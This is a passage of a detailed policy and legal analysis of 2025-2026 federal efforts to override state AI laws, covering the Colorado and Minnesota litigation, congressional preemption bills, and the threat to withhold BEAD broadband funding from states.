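The White House sent Congress its four-page proposal on March 20, urging it to preempt state AI laws that departed from the administration's approach and to pass legislation protecting children, intellectual property and free speech. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* described the proposal as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Axios expected Republicans to struggle to turn those priorities into a bill that included everything the White House wanted and that Democrats would also support. EPIC called the proposal "light on protection and heavy on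 promotion" of dangerous systems.

Axios reported on April 24 that the other three items due on March 11 were still missing: the FTC's policy statement, the Commerce list and the broadband notice. An FTC spokesman said the statement would come "very soon", but the commission did not release a draft for comment until July 1. Commerce did not answer Axios' questions. A White House official said only that there would be more progress in the weeks and months ahead.

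Commerce almost certainly did not publish its list on March 11, when it was due. Axios could not find the list six weeks later, and on June 22 Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, noted that Commerce had yet to publish either the list or the broadband notice. Some websites give a different account, including AI Law Wiki, whose *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* says the department published the list on March 11 and named the Colorado and California laws among the onerous ones. The site may have assumed that the department met its deadline.

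Commerce does not appear to have published the list since then. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws included the order, the March proposal and the FTC's draft statement, but no Commerce list. By then the list was more than eight months late. The FCC's 90 days had therefore not started, and no state had lost broadband money for being on the list.

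The delay probably has legal as well as bureaucratic causes. Axios observed that agencies had little time to develop new policies that would survive in court. Once Commerce names a law as onerous, it has to say why, and the state has a specific federal decision to dispute. Until the list is published, every state with an AI law has some reason to worry that its law might be on it. The delay may therefore have put some pressure on states, though much less than losing money would have.

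### Calls to state legislators

While the agencies worked on their assignments, the White House contacted state politicians directly. Axios reported that White House officials were intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills they disliked, and that they were responding to one bill at a time because they had no national policy to point to.

In Utah, for example, the White House told the state senate's leadership in February 2026 that it opposed HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. It did not become law. It is hard to be sure that White House opposition was the reason, because many state bills fail every year, but Republicans controlled both chambers and the governor's office.

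The Utah case also tests the administration's assurances about child safety, because the White House opposed a bill that was partly about protecting children. Nothing in section 8 barred it from doing so.

Calling state legislators directly was the quickest method the administration used against state AI laws. An official can call the day after a bill appears, without public notice or a statute, and there is no formal decision for a court to review. The method works best on politicians who want to stay on good terms with the president. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic sponsor of an AI safety bill in Illinois, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

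### How many laws the states passed

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm MultiState that S&P Global published. No comparable total for 2026 seems to exist yet, but by June legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, with Republicans among the sponsors, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy group, told the Associated Press. Nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 considered AI legislation, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association.

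California, New York and Illinois all require developers of the most advanced models to have protocols for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. Illinois went further with Edly-Allen's bill, SB 315, which also requires an independent auditor to check whether a developer follows its own policies. The bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, about five months after Trump signed his order. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted it among three enacted state laws on frontier AI.

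These figures make it unlikely that the order stopped states from legislating in general, but they do not measure how many bills legislators dropped or softened because of it. The Associated Press found states moving from broad laws, such as those holding developers responsible for biased systems, towards narrower ones on chatbots or AI in hiring. It attributed the shift to governors who had vetoed or otherwise blocked the broader measures as too hard on the industry. Some of those vetoes came before the order, so federal pressure cannot be the whole cause.

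### The cost of fifty sets of rules

Supporters of preemption argue that the growing number of state AI laws is itself the problem. A company that sells the same AI product across the country may face different definitions of a "high-risk" system or a "developer", different document requirements and different penalties from state to state. Its lawyers have to check each law, and each legislature may amend its law the following year. Jones warned that these inconsistencies raise compliance costs and create legal uncertainty, which makes it harder to develop new products. Trump's order said that start-ups suffer most, presumably because they have the fewest lawyers.

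There is good evidence that state activity is growing, but much weaker evidence of the burden it creates. Neither Jones nor the order gives an estimate in dollars or hours. The number of laws is not a reliable measure of the burden either. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) lists algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency among the subjects of state AI laws, and few companies will have to deal with all of them. The three frontier laws apply to large developers and overlap considerably, since Illinois borrowed from the other two. The start-up argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's original one, which covered many ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people.

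Some supporters would also keep more state-style protections than the order might suggest. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, so it would seem to count as one of the protections.

A strict federal standard would remove the differences between state rules as effectively as a light one, so even if those differences are expensive, Congress would still have to decide what a national rule should require. Trump asked for both uniformity and light regulation, but the leading House bill in 2026 combined uniformity with new duties for developers.

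### Preemption returns to Congress

That bill took months to negotiate. According to LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent much of that time looking for a Democrat to join him. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually did, and on June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that they wrote in an accompanying article that policy for such an important technology could last only if both parties wrote it.

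The draft would have restricted state laws for three years, rather than the ten years in the original moratorium. In exchange, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have introduced federal requirements on transparency, serious safety incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent checks on frontier developers.

Critics in both parties attacked it within days. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could no longer go beyond the federal rules (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

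Obernolte and Trahan then moved the draft's frontier provisions into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws to AI companies, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and decide what AI their own governments buy.

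The bill would also let the executive branch move quickly in an emergency, within limits Congress sets in advance. According to a summary from U.S. Representative Lori Trahan (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the restriction, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every such order, and no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

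The complaint that Congress is slow has more substance here. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Democrats then won the House in the November election, which gave Trahan's side more influence over the next version. On November 19 she called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. A court or an agency would have to decide which laws count as more protective, and that could cause further disputes. If Congress adopts her version, it will protect many of the stricter state laws that Trump told his agencies to challenge.

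## The federal challenge to Colorado's AI law

SB 24-205, the only state law that Trump named in the December 2025 order, never took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case fifteen days later. In May, after state politicians had spent two years trying to rewrite the law, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one.

### What the law required

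SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about a person or are a substantial factor in making it. These included decisions about hiring, housing, lending and education. If a bank used software to score loan applicants, for instance, the law would have placed duties on the software's developer and on the bank, as the "deployer".

*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the law's duties. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, which included both treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and unintentionally producing worse results for a protected group. Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what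 risks of discrimination its intended uses might create. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact, and tell consumers when it played a part in a consequential decision about them.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill in May 2024 with "reservations". Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* quotes his concern that it could "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". Polis also objected that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He somewhat overstated the contrast, because federal employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination for decades. Polis and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also complained of a "state-by-state patchwork" of regulation, as Trump later did.

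### xAI's free speech claim

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect on June 30. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opens by calling AI systems "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". The company argued that the law was too vague, burdened interstate commerce and denied equal protection, but its most developed claim concerned free speech.

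That claim rests on the premise that a model's output is speech, which the developer shapes through training. xAI argued that avoiding algorithmic discrimination would require it to retrain or adjust Grok, which would change Grok's answers, and that Colorado would then be making a company express the state's opinions. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* describes two further arguments. xAI said the law favoured one viewpoint about discrimination because it exempted certain systems meant to increase diversity. It also objected to the disclosure duties as compelled speech.

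xAI's case is harder to make because SB 24-205 would have covered Grok only when someone used it in a decision such as hiring or lending. A score that leads a bank to refuse a loan is part of a business transaction, and governments can regulate business transactions even when they involve words. The Supreme Court observed in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. xAI could cite *303 Creative* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. But that case was about custom creative work, which a credit score does not much resemble. xAI's stronger point may be that a general-purpose model uses the same training for hiring decisions and for conversation, so changing it for one purpose may affect the other. How much a developer can change one without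 the other is partly a technical question, and the court in xAI's case never heard evidence on it.

xAI has already had a setback on disclosure. Cooper and colleagues report that a federal court in California refused to block that state's law on disclosing training data while xAI challenged it, and that the company appealed.

### The Justice Department's equal protection claim

The Justice Department moved to join the Colorado case on April 24, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). A federal statute lets the department enter an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* reports that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made that certification the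 same day.

The department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and did not adopt xAI's free speech claim. It made two arguments.

The government argued first that SB 24-205 "compels discrimination" by making companies liable for disparate impact, in which a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. If a hiring tool recommends 30 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants, a developer who fears liability might raise women's scores to bring the rates together. On the government's theory, the state would then have pushed the developer to treat applicants differently because of their sex.

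The Supreme Court has taken this kind of worry seriously. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighter promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact liability is compatible with equal protection. The Court has never held that the two are incompatible. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into federal employment law in 1991, and the Court accepted it in housing law in 2015.

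A developer can also reduce a disparity without looking at anyone's sex or race. If the hiring tool marks people down for gaps in employment, and those gaps don't predict job performance, the developer can drop that factor for everyone. SB 24-205 required reasonable care, not equal rates. The government had a better argument where no neutral fix exists, but it asked the court to block the whole law.

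The same example helps assess Trump's charge that the law would force models to produce false results. Dropping a factor that predicts nothing should make the tool more accurate. Adjusting one group's scores when the original predictions were correct would make it less accurate, but the law did not direct developers to do that.

The government also argued that the law "authorizes discrimination" through its diversity exemption. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) described the exemption as a carve-out for "discriminatory algorithms", but it covered only systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. An employer might have relied on the exemption to advertise a job more widely among women, but federal employment law would still have governed whom it hired. Even so, this looks like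 the stronger of the government's two arguments, since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions made diversity much harder to defend as a reason for treating people differently. But winning on it might have achieved little, because a judge could have struck out the exemption and left the duties on developers in place.

This intervention fits the assignment Trump gave the AI Litigation Task Force, but Cooper and colleagues note that the department's announcement did not mention the Task Force. It quoted the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions, who could have brought the case without the Task Force. In November the department created another AI task force, this one to police misuse of the technology. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported that it would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving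 AI.

### A pause, then a new law

On the day the Justice Department intervened, it joined xAI and Weiser in asking the court to suspend the case, because legislators might soon replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the arrangement on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado would not penalise violations that occurred before the court ruled on a preliminary injunction or in the two weeks after the ruling. Such an injunction would temporarily block the law while the case continues. Cooper and colleagues describe Weiser's promise more narrowly, as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. The company agreed not to ask for the injunction until Weiser had finished writing the rules for the law.

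The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. As DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which both xAI and the Justice Department had attacked. It applies from January 1, 2027.

Much of the remaining law concerns what a company must tell people. *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, explains that the law covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, but not trivial or clerical uses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A deployer must give notice that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, but not a score or a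 prediction. Small companies and nonprofits must also comply.

Holland & Knight (2026) note that SB 26-189 also voids contract terms that would make one company cover the losses another incurs from its own discriminatory use of automated tools. A software buyer therefore cannot pass all of its legal risk to the developer, nor can the developer pass all of its risk to the buyer. Someone refused a loan would learn more about the decision than before, but the developer would no longer have a specific duty under this law to look for discrimination in advance.

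xAI's lawsuit has not ended. Weiser's department published draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on them on October 26, so the company's time to seek an injunction had not yet come. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as still suspended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) raised the possibility that the suit could delay the new law as well. xAI would have to rework its case to achieve that, because its main target no longer exists.

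Businesses are still unsure how strictly Colorado will enforce the new law. The department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a statement does not bind the department later, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear.

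### How far federal pressure caused the repeal

Colorado had begun to retreat from SB 24-205 well before the federal government went to court. Legislators tried and failed to amend the law in their regular 2025 session, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). That August, Polis called a special session, and legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. StateScoop reports that he also set up a working group to redraft it.

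The working group published its draft on March 17, 2026, 23 days before xAI sued. Rocky Mountain Voice reports that the draft already removed the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Neither lawsuit can have prompted that change. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the final law to several years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about the cost to business.

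The timing is consistent with some federal influence. In late April, with the session due to end in mid-May, nobody had introduced a bill based on the working group's draft. The legislature passed one fifteen days after the Justice Department intervened. In 2025 it had faced a similar deadline and only postponed the law, so the prospect of defending the old duty against the federal government may have helped persuade holdouts. The December order, which threatened broadband money, also came three months before the draft.

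But June 30 was approaching with or without a lawsuit, and that is enough to explain the hurry. The court-approved pause may even have reduced the urgency, because legislators could have adjourned without a bill and companies would not have faced immediate penalties. Federal pressure may have affected when or how easily the bill passed, but it probably did not determine the bill's contents. The administration was slow to adjust to the repeal. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal still named the old law.

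### The interstate commerce argument

The first legal ground in Trump's instructions to the Task Force was that some state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and courts infer that states may not obstruct that trade too much, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

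Courts usually strike down a state law that openly favours local businesses over outsiders. If a law treats both alike, they apply the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which the law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Bruce Church grew high-quality cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them at its plant just across the border in California. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that buyers would know where they were grown. Complying would have required a new plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the company because Arizona's interest in its growers' reputation did not justify that cost.

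*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made the argument harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small spaces. Nearly all the farms affected were in other states, and the producers argued that the law in effect regulated farming across the country. All nine justices rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid if it has large effects in other states. The producers lost, but the justices divided over the *Pike* test. Four would have let the producers try to prove that the burden was excessive, while three of the five who ruled against them thought judges had no way to weigh economic costs against a moral aim such as preventing cruelty. Six justices were willing to keep applying the test in such cases, so it survives.

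SB 24-205 applied to Colorado developers as well as outside ones, so a challenger would have had to rely on *Pike*. xAI could argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a separate one for Colorado. A judge might answer that many of the duties concerned paperwork and notices, which a company can prepare for a single state. The judge would also have to consider Colorado's interest in protecting residents against discrimination in jobs and housing, which is weightier than Arizona's interest in the reputation of its melons, the one at stake in *Pike*. The challenger's case would be stronger if two states imposed incompatible requirements on the same model, because no single version could comply with both.

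The Justice Department left this argument to xAI. Cooper and colleagues found nothing in the federal complaint about the law's effects on other states. One reason may be that the department entered the case under a statute available only for equal protection suits. Another may be *Ross*. The department did include interstate commerce claims in its 2025 suits against the climate laws of New York and Vermont, but it does not appear to have made the argument in court against any state AI law.

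### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

In August the Justice Department supported xAI a second time, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people. The ban had passed the state's two chambers by a combined vote of 197 to 1. It applies to anyone who controls a website, app or program that lets users make these images, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. Penalties run up to $500,000, and a company can be liable even if it did not know what a user was doing.

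xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. According to Fortune (2026), it did not dispute the state's interest in stopping people from distributing such images without consent. It argued that the law covers too much protected speech because it makes no exception for consent, art or parody, so that xAI could be punished for letting a user alter a picture of himself. It also said that it already forbids the conduct. Minnesota replied that a company's terms of service work only after the harm, when someone has found the image and reported it. The state also contended that xAI could not sue on behalf of its users.

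On August 18 the department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give a court its views without becoming a party. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law. It argued that Minnesota had gone further than Congress, which in 2025 gave platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a complaint. Federal law covers only people who act knowingly, and it exempts matters of public concern. The department wrote that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part was so broad that it could cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

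That example is a good criticism of the drafting, but a state law is not invalid just because it is stricter than a federal one. The department also complained of "50 discordant state" standards and cited Trump's executive orders, which cannot override Minnesota's law.

The filing is also in tension with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting children. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The department did say it shared Minnesota's goal.

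Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. He wrote that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI would have sued sooner if it had feared irreparable harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, so the ruling gives little guidance on how far states can go in regulating AI images. xAI appealed the same day.

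### The earlier suits over climate laws

Trump had tried a similar approach with state climate policy. In Executive Order 14260, signed on April 8, 2025, he told the attorney general to act against state laws that burden domestic energy, especially those on climate change. By May 1 the Justice Department had sued four states. The department was much slower on AI, first going to court four and a half months after the December order.

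The department later added a fifth state. The cases have gone as follows:

| State | What the federal government wanted to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | A planned state lawsuit against fossil fuel companies | A judge dismissed the federal case in January 2026 |
| Hawaii | A state lawsuit against fossil fuel companies | A judge dismissed the federal case in April 2026 |
| New York | A law to collect $75 billion from fossil fuel companies over 25 years | A judge struck down the law in August 2026, in a different suit |
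| Vermont | A similar law | Challenges still pending in September 2026 |
| Minnesota | A state lawsuit against oil and gas companies | The department sued in May 2026 |

In Michigan, the court found that the federal government lacked standing because it had not shown the kind of injury that lets a party sue. In Hawaii, the judge found that the state wanted damages for deceptive marketing and was not trying to regulate emissions. Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the government declined a chance to rewrite its complaint and the judge then dismissed the case with prejudice, which bars the government from bringing the same claim again. The department disagreed with the ruling and said it was "exploring all options".

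The department had less trouble with standing in Colorado because it joined a case that xAI had already brought, and xAI could point to duties the law would impose on the company.

Trump wanted New York to lose, but his order did not prompt the lawsuit. According to Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026), 22 states and several industry groups filed it in February 2025, two months before he signed the order. The judge held that the Clean Air Act, a federal statute, barred New York from imposing this liability. In *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026), Jones Day expects the ruling to weigh heavily in Vermont, where the same appeals court precedent is binding.

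The New York challengers could rely on an act of Congress that had governed air pollution for decades. Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI, so the Justice Department has had to base its challenges to state AI laws mainly on the Constitution.

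## Broadband money as pressure on states

Section 5 of the December 2025 order uses federal funding to pressure states over their AI laws. It covers the $21 billion left over in BEAD, the federal broadband programme, and, in less specific terms, the discretionary grants that agencies across the government award to states. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge before it can stop a state from enforcing an AI law, but an agency can withhold a grant without going to court, and the state has to sue if it wants the money.

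### Where the $21 billion came from

Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law to bring fast internet service to places without it. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs the programme. Under the statute, the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*, each state gets at least $100 million. Most of the rest depends on how many "unserved" homes and businesses a state has, those without a reliable connection of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. States can use the money to build networks. They can also spend it on mapping, on helping people afford devices and get online, and on anything else NTIA finds necessary to the programme's goals. Officials call these other uses "non-deployment".

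NTIA divided the $42.45 billion among 56 states and territories in June 2023. Two years later, under Trump, it restructured the programme. It told states to favour the cheapest proposals over fibre-optic cable, dropped many Biden-era requirements and, as Bullock notes, withdrew approval of all the non-deployment spending states had planned. Building plans then cost far less than the sums set aside, which left the $21 billion. NTIA made these changes through a policy notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *New BEAD Rules Subject to Congressional Review, GAO Finds* (2025), GAO later decided the notice was a rule, which NTIA should have sent to Congress before it took effect.

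NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, calls the remaining money "savings". Four House Democrats replied that it belongs to the states, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026). The statute supports them at least in part, because NTIA must redistribute any money a state has not used by the deadline to other states. Nothing in that provision returns it to the Treasury. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February 2026 that sending it back "is not the plan".

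Under section 5(a), a state whose AI laws the Commerce Department lists as "onerous" would lose only this leftover money and keep its grant for building networks.

### What conditions the law allows

The Constitution lets Congress spend money for the general welfare, and the Supreme Court allows it to attach conditions to that money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld a law that withheld 5 per cent of federal highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. But it also held that Congress must state a condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting, that the condition must relate to the purpose of the money, and that the pressure must not amount to compulsion.

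South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 per cent of its budget. In 2012 the Court found that Congress had gone too far, because states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, risked losing all their existing Medicaid money. That money made up over a tenth of an average state's budget. As a share of the state budget, the leftover BEAD money would probably fall between these two cases for a poor rural state, and close to South Dakota's for a rich one.

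Those limits apply to Congress, and an agency must also show that Congress authorised the condition. Bullock's basic argument against section 5(a) is that Congress wrote a formula for dividing BEAD money and did not let NTIA withhold it to pursue unrelated policies. NTIA may reject a state's plan if the proposed spending breaks the programme's rules or is not in the public interest, and it may take money back for poor performance, waste or fraud. Once it approves a final plan, it "shall make available" the rest of the state's allocation. None of these provisions mentions a state's other laws.

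In a March 2026 letter to Roth, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) called withholding money over AI laws "blatantly unlawful." They also called it an impoundment, which is when the executive refuses to spend money Congress has appropriated.

NTIA would probably rely on its power to judge the public interest. Sean Conway, its former general counsel, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) that the statute gives the agency's head a lot of leeway and that challenging the use of this power could be difficult. He was more interested in how NTIA would connect AI laws to broadband. Trump's order includes a possible connection, since it tells NTIA to explain how fragmented state AI regulation threatens BEAD networks and the growth of AI applications that need fast connections.

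Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, because a law that makes AI companies publish safety information has no obvious effect on a company laying cable. The administration could argue somewhat more plausibly that people are more likely to pay for fast internet if there are more AI services to use. But by the same reasoning, NTIA could object to almost any state law that affects an online business.

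### The Rhode Island ruling

States have already won a case over a similar condition. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to keep federal money from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. That April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told all recipients of his department's grants that they had to cooperate with federal immigration officers, and the department began adding this requirement to its grant agreements. Twenty states sued before signing any agreement that included it.

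The chief federal judge in Rhode Island, McConnell (2025), in *Memorandum and Order*, ruled for the states on November 4, 2025. He accepted three arguments:

- Congress had not given the department authority to impose the condition.
- The condition was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to have adequate reasons for what they do.
- It violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

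According to FreightWaves' *Judge rejects DOT’s immigration enforcement tie*, McConnell wrote that Congress could have tried to tie transport money to immigration enforcement, but he saw no clear indication that it had. One could argue much the same about BEAD, since Congress could have tried to tie that money to state AI laws but gave no clear indication of doing so.

McConnell permanently barred the condition for the District of Columbia and the states that had sued, which by then included Kentucky. The government appealed on January 2, 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation* still listed the case as ongoing that July.

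Courts in the region have continued to rule against the administration on grants. In August the First Circuit appeals court, which covers Rhode Island, upheld an order to unfreeze infrastructure and climate money that Congress had approved (Law360's *1st Circ. Agrees Feds Can't Block Climate, Infrastructure Funds*). In November a Rhode Island judge permanently barred immigration conditions on public safety grants (Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement*). But winning in court has not always ended the pressure. In October, 20 states and the District of Columbia complained that the administration was still imposing such conditions in violation of earlier rulings (Law360's *States Say DHS Tying Grants To Immigration Agenda, Again*).

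### Why a BEAD case would be harder

Congress gave NTIA's BEAD decisions unusual protection from court review, presumably so that lawsuits would not delay construction. Under section 1702(n) of the statute, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can review them, and it must uphold a decision unless it finds corruption, fraud, bias or misconduct. This wording closely follows the test for overturning a private arbitrator's award, which is one of the hardest to meet in American law. An honest mistake about the law would not normally be enough. Section 1702(o) exempts the decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states probably could not use the "arbitrary and capricious" argument that worked in Rhode Island.

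States could reply that these provisions protect only decisions NTIA makes "under" the BEAD statute, and that imposing a condition Congress never authorised is not such a decision. McConnell accepted a related argument. The Transportation Department had cited several statutes that send challenges to the appeals courts when an agency acts "under" them. He held that those statutes did not apply, because the department had imposed one policy on all its grants without invoking any of them.

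That reasoning is less helpful for BEAD. NTIA's condition would apply to a single programme, and Trump's order names the parts of the BEAD statute that the condition must be consistent with. Bullock also warns that courts treat this kind of exception as narrow.

Another part of the ruling may be more useful to states. The federal government generally cannot be sued without its consent, but McConnell held that this immunity does not cover an official who exceeds the powers Congress granted or acts unconstitutionally. States can bring such claims without relying on the Administrative Procedure Act. But a judge in Washington, D.C., would not have to follow his ruling and would still have to decide whether section 1702(n) allows the claim.

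Bullock thought states would have "at least a decent chance". Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff who advises investors, called it a "material chance" in a note that Broadband Breakfast quoted.

### The threat to other grants

Under Section 5(b), agencies are to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants, which potentially puts much more money at risk. Bullock estimates that the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and that more than a quarter of it is discretionary. By that estimate, each year's discretionary grants total more than ten times the leftover BEAD money.

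Agencies would need a legal basis for each programme. Some statutes specify what an agency must consider when choosing among applicants, while others leave it almost free to choose. Bullock expects most grants to be safe, because Congress did not anticipate that anyone would withhold them over AI regulation, but thinks a few may relate closely enough to technology policy to support a condition. The Administrative Procedure Act covers most grant programmes, so states would usually have a better case over these grants than over BEAD. Their case would be strongest if an agency put one condition on everything it funds, as the Transportation Department did.

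The signed order, unlike the leaked draft, required agencies to consult David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, as they reviewed their grants. Bullock thought this might make agencies slightly more willing to withhold money, though he doubted Sacks had the staff to examine every programme.

### Guidance that kept slipping

By March 2026, states were waiting for two documents from NTIA: general guidance on how they could spend the leftover money, and the notice on AI laws that Trump had ordered. Neither appeared that month. In April, Lutnick told senators he hoped to finish the general guidance within two months. At a House hearing on June 30, covered in Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), Roth promised the general guidance "this summer".

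Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked Roth at the hearing about the AI condition. Roth said that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship" but that NTIA had made "no final decision". He promised that the result would comply with the law. Matsui objected that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI. She co-sponsors a bill to repeal Trump's order.

On September 3 NTIA released part of the money for more construction. States could propose projects for homes and businesses that had been left out of the earlier round, for example because federal maps wrongly showed them as having service or another provider had defaulted. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that NTIA did not give an amount and left other uses to "subsequent guidance". The next day the agency said this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan,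 *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

The delay has annoyed Republicans as well as Democrats. In March, three Republican senators, from Nebraska, Kansas and Maine, asked for the extra construction round. At the end of September, six senators, including Republicans from Maine and Louisiana, urged Lutnick and Roth to release the remaining guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). NTIA does not appear to have issued the AI notice since then.

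### California's dispute over broadband rules

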